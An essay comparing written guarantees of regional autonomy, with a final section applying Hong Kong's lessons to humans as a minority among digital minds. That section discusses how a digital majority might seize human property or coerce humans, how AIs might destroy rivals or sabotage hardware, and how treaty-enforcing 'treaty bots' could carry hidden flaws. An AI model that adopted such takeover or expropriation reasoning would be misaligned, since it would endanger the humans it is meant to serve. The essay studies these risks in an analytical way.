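The ruler of Jammu and Kashmir, a mostly Muslim state that Pakistan also claimed, joined India in October 1947 and handed over only defence, foreign affairs and communications. Article 370 of India's constitution preserved this special status, although its heading called it temporary. The president could extend other parts of the constitution to the state with the state government's agreement, but could end Article 370 only if the state's constituent assembly recommended it. That assembly dissolved in 1957 without recommending that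 the article end.

From the 1950s on, India's presidents used the extension power to apply most of the Indian constitution to Jammu and Kashmir, so the state had lost much of its autonomy long before 2019. On 5 August 2019, the state had no elected government and New Delhi was ruling it directly. The president treated the consent of a governor appointed by New Delhi as the state's consent, and the national parliament, in place of the state's legislature, gave the recommendation needed to end the state's autonomy. India sent in thousands of extra troops, cut off phones and the internet, detained local politicians and divided the state into two territories under central control.

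In December 2023 five judges of India's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the end of Kashmir's special status. They criticised how the government had reworded Article 370, but held that once Kashmir's constituent assembly had dissolved, the president could act without it. The government said the article had encouraged separatism and held back development. Critics said New Delhi had consented on Kashmir's behalf.

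### Tibet's 1951 agreement

In October 1950 Chinese troops defeated Tibet's small army. The following May, Tibetan delegates in Beijing signed a seventeen-point agreement. According to the Dalai Lama, they had no authority from their government to do so. China promised not to alter Tibet's political system or the Dalai Lama's powers, and not to force reforms on Tibet. Tibet accepted Chinese troops and agreed that its army would gradually become part of China's. The agreement named no court or outside guarantor.

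Some American diplomats urged the Dalai Lama to reject the agreement and go abroad. He returned to Lhasa, and his government accepted the agreement that autumn. By the end of 1954 the Chinese army had finished two roads to Lhasa, which made it much easier to supply a garrison. This is the clearest case here of a written agreement making the weaker side complacent, although Tibet had no good alternative after its defeat.

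The agreement may also have delayed Beijing's reforms in central Tibet. Beijing treated the Tibetan areas further east as parts of ordinary provinces that the agreement did not cover, and the land reform it pushed through there in the mid-1950s provoked a revolt. In 1957, Mao Zedong postponed reform in the area under the agreement for at least six years. Central Tibet was also more remote and had a stronger government of its own, so the agreement does not fully explain the delay, but this is better evidence that written autonomy can delay central control than anything from Hong Kong.

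The revolt reached Lhasa in March 1959. The Dalai Lama fled to India and repudiated the agreement, and China dissolved his government. Beijing says the rebels broke the agreement. Siroky and Cuffe date Tibet's loss of autonomy to 1949, before China signed the agreement, and so leave out the eight years when the Dalai Lama's government kept working under Chinese control.

### Macau

Macau, a former Portuguese territory of fewer than 700,000 people, is the closest comparison because Beijing gave it nearly the same written terms. China and Portugal signed a joint declaration in 1987, and China took over in December 1999 under a Basic Law with the same rules on amendment and interpretation as Hong Kong's. Unlike Hong Kong's, Macau's Basic Law does not name universal suffrage as an aim.

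Beijing has had little reason to use its powers in Macau. The city's legislature passed its own security law in 2009 without mass protest, and Macau has never had a large opposition. Its government relies on casino taxes and employs many residents. Even so, the space for dissent has narrowed. In 2021 the election authorities barred 21 candidates, most of them democrats, on loyalty grounds, and the city's highest court upheld the decision. Portugal has said far less about Macau than Britain has about Hong Kong.

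The same text therefore led to an open clash in one city and a quiet narrowing of autonomy in the other, because the first city's population asked for more.

### The cases side by side

| Region | Who can amend | Who interprets | Who holds force | Outside guarantor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Beijing alone | Standing Committee, finally | Beijing commands the army; the city runs the police | Britain, with no court to go to | Political freedoms cut back; economic promises mostly kept |
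| Macau | Beijing alone | Standing Committee, finally | As in Hong Kong | Portugal, with no court to go to | Formally intact; democrats barred from elections |
| Åland | Both parliaments together | Finland's Supreme Court, on conflicts of authority | Finland, but the islands are demilitarised | League of Nations until 1946 | Has lasted more than a century |
| South Tyrol | Italy's parliament, which since 2026 must first seek local agreement | Italy's Constitutional Court | Italy | Austria, with access to the International Court of Justice | Wide autonomy; court rulings narrowed it and a reform restored some powers |
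| Eritrea | UN General Assembly, on the UN commissioner's reading | UN General Assembly, on the same reading | Ethiopia commanded the army; Eritrea ran the police | The UN, which did not act | Ethiopia ended it after ten years |
| Jammu and Kashmir | India's president, with state bodies that New Delhi could replace | India's Supreme Court | India | None | India ended it in 2019 |
| Tibet, 1951 | No rule | No rule | China | None | China ended it after eight years |

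Seven cases are too few for a proper test, and they are not a random sample. They include famous successes, such as Åland and South Tyrol, and famous failures, such as Eritrea and Tibet, but no regions that lost their autonomy quietly or asked for written autonomy and never got it. The cases also differ in much besides their safeguards. Finland and Italy are prosperous democracies whose neighbours long ago stopped claiming Åland and South Tyrol. India is a democracy too, but Pakistan still claims Kashmir and the two countries have fought wars over it. Central governments may simply tolerate autonomy where they do not fear losing the territory.

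A better test would look at many regions over time and record each safeguard separately. Siroky and Cuffe's study is broad enough, but it sorts groups by whether they have autonomy, not by what protects it.

### Which safeguard does the most work

No safeguard in the table worked alone. Tibet had little more than a written text. Eritrea had an outside guarantor with the sole right to change the terms, but the guarantor did nothing. Jammu and Kashmir had a consent rule and an independent supreme court, but the consent rule depended on an assembly that had dissolved and a state government that New Delhi could replace. South Tyrol had a vigilant neighbour and a court, but still gradually lost powers through court rulings.

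The most important safeguard seems to be a court that the central government does not control and usually obeys. South Tyrol's autonomy lasted and grew for decades without a rule requiring local consent, while the province could challenge national laws in the Constitutional Court. Hong Kong's legislators had a right of consent over election rules, but it failed because nobody could stop Beijing from bypassing it. The strength of a consent rule therefore depends on the body that decides whether the government has complied.

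An independent court protects a region much better if the text gives it a firm rule to apply. Åland's autonomy act does, because any amendment needs the approval of an elected parliament that Finland cannot replace with its own appointees. In the Kashmir case, India's judges had only a clause about an assembly that no longer existed. An outside state with a lasting interest also helps, mainly by continuing to raise the issue, as Austria did over South Tyrol for more than seventy years, whereas the UN had no such interest in Eritrea.

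The sceptics are right that a written guarantee rarely holds by itself against a determined government, but wrong that it is worthless, because it gives courts, neighbours and protesters something to hold the government to. Formal and informal enforcement also differ less than the sceptics suggest. Finland's Supreme Court has no soldiers, and ministers obey it because officials, rival parties and voters would turn on a government that did not. Similar informal pressure protected Hong Kong in 2003.

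## What the case suggests for a human minority among digital minds

Hong Kong and the other autonomous regions were human communities under human governments. Some writers on artificial intelligence think humans could one day be a minority among digital minds, which are persons or agents that run on computers. Researchers dispute whether any existing AI system has experiences or interests of its own, and a digital majority may never exist. If one did, humans would need a promise that would hold after the other side had become much stronger, as Hong Kong's people did in 1984. This comparison is an inference from Hong Kong's history and does not come from the literature on digital minds.

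### Why digital minds might outnumber humans

Humans could become a minority mainly because digital minds can be copied. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software can be reproduced exactly and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. Companies would keep building computers as long as the minds on them earned enough to cover the cost. A population increase that takes humans centuries could therefore happen within part of one human lifetime.

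Digital minds would probably also cost less to keep alive. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy one human needs for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so a human would use 120 times as much energy as a digital mind. Competition among so many workers could push wages down towards the cost of running a digital mind, and humans could not live on that. An equal basic income for everyone would shrink in the same way.

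All this assumes that digital minds are possible, that the law treats them as persons, and that governments let people copy them freely. The last of these conditions is the easiest to change.

Under ordinary democratic principles, a huge digital majority would be entitled to control the government, including welfare payments and property law. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) conclude in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the making of such minds. Otherwise, a party that lost an election by a million votes could make a million supporters before the next one.

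Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves should have to share their vote with the copies. They test such rules by asking whether people would accept them for humans with the same abilities, and a country whose citizens could clone themselves at will would surely adopt a similar rule. A privilege given to humans simply because they are human is harder to defend, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

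### A very small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources. Humans could get everything, digital minds could get everything, or digital minds could get 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. They assume that digital minds could turn resources into wellbeing far more efficiently than humans. Someone who wants the greatest total wellbeing would then find the third option almost exactly as good as the second. Humans might find the third option more than 90 per cent as good as having everything, because the economy would be so much larger. If wealth grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would be a hundred times all of today's wealth.

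They say the harder task is to stop one side from trampling the other afterwards. The negotiators of the Joint Declaration left the same problem unsolved.

If humans held only a tiny share of the economy, the digital majority would gain little by taking it. That would protect humans much better against a majority that wanted their wealth than against one that feared them. Hong Kong's economy was also small beside the mainland's, but Beijing tightened its control because it feared a political threat.

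A digital majority could have reason to fear that humans might build rival minds or secretly mistreat digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a mind, including private computers, because an owner could secretly imprison or abuse minds there. The concern is reasonable, but it would also justify inspecting every computer in a self-governing human territory. Beijing's claim that national security lay outside Hong Kong's autonomy gave it a similar justification for intervening in the city.

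### Who would hold each power

Humans might ask for a charter of rights that applied everywhere, or for a territory of their own.

| Power | Who holds it in Hong Kong | Who might hold it under a digital majority |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the text | Beijing | A common legislature with mostly digital voters, unless humans had a veto |
| Interpreting it | Standing Committee, finally | A court or other body, perhaps one that the majority appoints |
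| Judging cases | Local judges, bound by Beijing's interpretations | Human, digital or mixed courts |
| Police and armed force | The city's police and Beijing's army | Probably digital minds and robots |
| Guaranteeing it from outside | Britain, with no court to go to | Possibly nobody |

Åland's parliament can veto changes to its autonomy act, and a human territory's parliament could have the same power. But if every resident could vote, digital minds could move in and outvote the humans within days. They could then leave the veto in place but control the parliament that held it, much as Beijing kept the Legislative Council but changed who chose its members.

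A human veto would need an electorate that newcomers could not join at will, and someone would have to decide who counted as human. Bostrom and Shulman hold that a person could survive as an accurate computer emulation of their brain. If the charter's interpreter counted such emulations as human, a few emulated people could copy themselves until they made up most of the human electorate. Hong Kong's first constitutional crisis was also about membership. Beijing overruled the city's highest court on which children had the right to live there.

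Humans now own the computers and write the laws, so their position is closer to Britain's before 1997 than to Hong Kong's. They could avoid Britain's mistake of handing everything over at once by transferring power in stages and keeping something valuable until each safeguard had worked for a while. But the digital minds that a charter was meant to bind might not exist when humans wrote it, and could fairly say that they had never agreed to it.

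### Property and the fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, argues that humans would be safer if AIs could own property too. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. On his account, this would hold even if AIs neither liked humans nor wanted their labour. Humans could live on income from land and shares, and an AI with its own savings would hesitate to help seize those assets. If one group of owners lost everything, the others would wonder who was next, and people would work and invest less.

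Assadi gives the example of Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards.

He accepts that AIs might settle on a different rule, reserving property for a single superintelligent AI, for AIs that coordinate far better than humans, or for AIs in general. He considers all three unlikely if AIs develop gradually and become part of human companies and legal systems. He puts the chance of a sudden jump, in which AI software rapidly improves itself, at 5 to 10 per cent.

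In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a 2026 interview for his podcast AXRP, Filan objected that humans who produced nothing would be easy to tell from AIs that still worked, so the AIs could take the humans' property without frightening anyone productive. Assadi replied that every AI may become obsolete when better ones arrive, and would then be an idle owner too. Even if the strongest AIs had no such worry, the weaker ones might refuse to work for the same wages.

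Filan then pointed out that the strongest AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn the land into more Americans. Assadi answered that AIs under threat could wreck their own computers first, since computers break more easily than land. Filan thought owners would protect valuable computers better, and the two agreed that the question was open.

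Hong Kong gives each of them some support. Beijing left the city's currency, taxes and most private property alone, likely in part because interfering would have damaged investors' confidence. But the authorities froze the assets of *Apple Daily* and are trying to confiscate some of Jimmy Lai's wealth, and companies still raise large sums in the city. Confiscation after a criminal conviction is far less than the total expropriation that Assadi discusses, but investors evidently saw little resemblance between themselves and an opposition publisher. If a seizure frightens only the owners who think they resemble the victim, Filan's first objection is strong.

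Assadi's own example of the Cherokee supports the same conclusion. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as American policy encouraged, but the government still removed them from their land in the 1830s. Assadi says the removal made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. It does not seem to have made white landowners fear for their own farms.

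Zimbabwe is a closer parallel for a group that gives up power. Its 1980 constitution reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for the white minority and, for ten years, limited the government's power to take land. Parliament abolished the reserved seats in 1987, and from 2000 the government seized thousands of white-owned farms. The economy collapsed, as Assadi would expect, but that prospect had not deterred the government.

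### Trade between humans and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026, *Virginia Law Review*) relies on the gains from trade more than on the fear of expropriation. It proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm.

Salib and Goldstein begin with a single confrontation, using invented numbers. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack, although both would prefer peace. A pact not to fight would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They note that parties "cannot credibly commit to not capture or destroy the institutions that enforce contracts."

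Courts can enforce small trades, however. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades give each side more than 5,000, which makes peace the better choice. Peace is still not the only stable outcome, because a side that expects an attack should attack first. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help signal peaceful intentions.

Their simple model does not discount later gains. They say discounting would generally just require more trades, but this holds only for very patient traders. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series starting at 3 is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Trades might be frequent enough to meet that condition, but an AI that expected humans to become useless soon would expect far fewer trades.

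Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if humans have nothing to offer. They think comparative advantage could keep human labour valuable even after AIs are better at every task. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour should still pay an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers. But if it was short of energy, it would do better to take the energy that humans need to live.

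Salib and Goldstein also discuss property owners who cannot vote. Governments generally respect the contracts and property of foreign companies and resident immigrants, because ruinous taxes would end the gains from dealing with them. They therefore make no firm prediction about whether AIs should have political rights. The same reasoning could apply to humans under a digital majority, and it roughly describes Hong Kong since 2021, where residents' savings are mostly safe but ordinary voters choose few of the legislators.

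Hong Kong suggests that property rights can survive the loss of self-government, at least for a few years, but do little to restore it. A human minority might be rich yet have no say in its own laws. Some people would gladly accept that, but their wealth would depend on tax and property laws that others wrote.

### Where the comparison fails

Hong Kong's economic weight within China shrank over about three decades, which gave residents time to protest, adapt or leave. Humans might have only a few years. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience 23 years, the time from the handover to the 2020 security law, in about eight days.

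Politics would not speed up as much as digital minds, because power stations and factories would still take time to build. Even so, Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often in digital time as they have historically in human time, a human would have to live through an implausible number of them. They also expect rivals to race for growth before they fight, and coercion to become easy and tempting once one side is far ahead.

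A human economy might also be worth much less to a digital majority than Hong Kong is to China. Humans who lived on rents and dividends would provide no service comparable to the city's financial markets. Their best hope might be that the majority would lose more by taking their property than by leaving it alone.

Hong Kong's people could also turn to other countries for refuge and support. Humans under a worldwide digital majority might have no other state to appeal to and nowhere to go. If there were several digital societies, one might shelter humans, perhaps to embarrass a rival.

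Digital minds might not act as one body, which would help humans. The Communist Party can decide for China, but digital minds could have as many factions as people do, and some would have human friends and customers. Humans could look for allies among them, as Hong Kong's democrats found one in a business party in 2003. But copies of a single mind might share its goals and coordinate better than any political party. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs an unrestricted right to reproduce, partly for this reason.

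### Enforcers built to follow a text

The biggest difference may be that engineers could build an independent enforcer, which Hong Kong never had. Bostrom and Shulman use the term "treaty bot" for an AI committed to enforcing a treaty, constitution or law, including one on minority rights. Exact copying could keep that commitment from weakening. They note that the same technology could also be used to enforce tyranny.

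The two sides might build a treaty bot together, but Bostrom and Shulman point out that this fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other cannot detect. Alternatively, the less capable side, probably humans, could design the bot and the more capable side could inspect it, but this fails if the less capable side cannot build a good enough one. Assadi raises the same two problems, though he discusses treaty bots mainly as a way for AIs to make deals with each other.

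Humans could build an automated enforcer early, while they still understood the minds it was meant to restrain, but it would later have to withstand much more capable minds. It would still have to interpret phrases such as "a high degree of autonomy", and it would do so as its builders had taught it to, even where they had been wrong. It would also need force of its own, or it would be in much the same position as Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal. But if it had enough force to restrain the majority, it would be the real sovereign, as Hobbes argued of any judge who could punish a king.

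Shulman and Bostrom also suggest shaping the majority by creating mostly contented digital minds that want to protect humans and would design their successors to do so too. Britain had no such influence over China's future leaders. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's consent in advance, since many people would object to genetically engineering children to hold particular views. The influence also might not last. Assadi told Filan that the first AIs will probably be easy to align with human wishes, but that their values will drift as people make and copy new ones. If he is right, a human charter would eventually depend on digital minds that nobody had designed to support it.
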